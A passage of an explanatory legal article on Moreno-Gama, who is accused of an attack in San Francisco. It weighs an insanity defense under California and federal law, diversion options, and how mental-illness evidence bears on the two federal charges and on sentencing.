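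The public evidence points toward that kind of thinking. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote about advocating for others to "commit crimes", and prosecutors say he fled after the attack. In January he told Mills, the podcast host, that people should exhaust peaceful means first, so he understood the usual objection to violence then. The defense would need strong medical evidence that he had lost this understanding by April.

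An insanity defense would also have to persuade all twelve jurors. *Lindsay Clancy's holdout juror shows ongoing skepticism of the 'insanity defense'* (Levenson, CNN, 2026) examines a triple-murder trial in Massachusetts in which a single juror held out. Prosecutors there must prove that a defendant was sane, but in California Moreno-Gama would have to prove that he was insane.

If an insanity defense succeeded, a court would normally commit Moreno-Gama to a state hospital for up to the longest sentence he could have received, which is life on the most serious charges. He could ask for release once treatment had worked, but would have to show that he was no longer dangerous.

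### How the federal rules differ

Federal courts use a similar test for competence, but the other federal rules are less favorable to him. Federal law has no equivalent of California's diversion law. Federal prosecutors decide whom to admit to their own diversion programs, and they would be unlikely to accept someone they accuse of traveling to San Francisco to kill.

The federal insanity defense is also harder to prove than California's. Congress tightened it in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity for shooting President Ronald Reagan. A defendant must now show by clear and convincing evidence that a *severe* mental illness left him unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. The same medical evidence could therefore meet California's standard but not the federal one.

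Neither of the two federal charges requires an intent to kill, so evidence that illness prevented that intent would do little to defeat them. Moreno-Gama's lawyers could use the evidence to argue that he never meant to burn the headquarters, but that wouldn't rebut the charge of possessing an unregistered device. The evidence might help him more at sentencing, where a judge could consider both his purpose and his illness.
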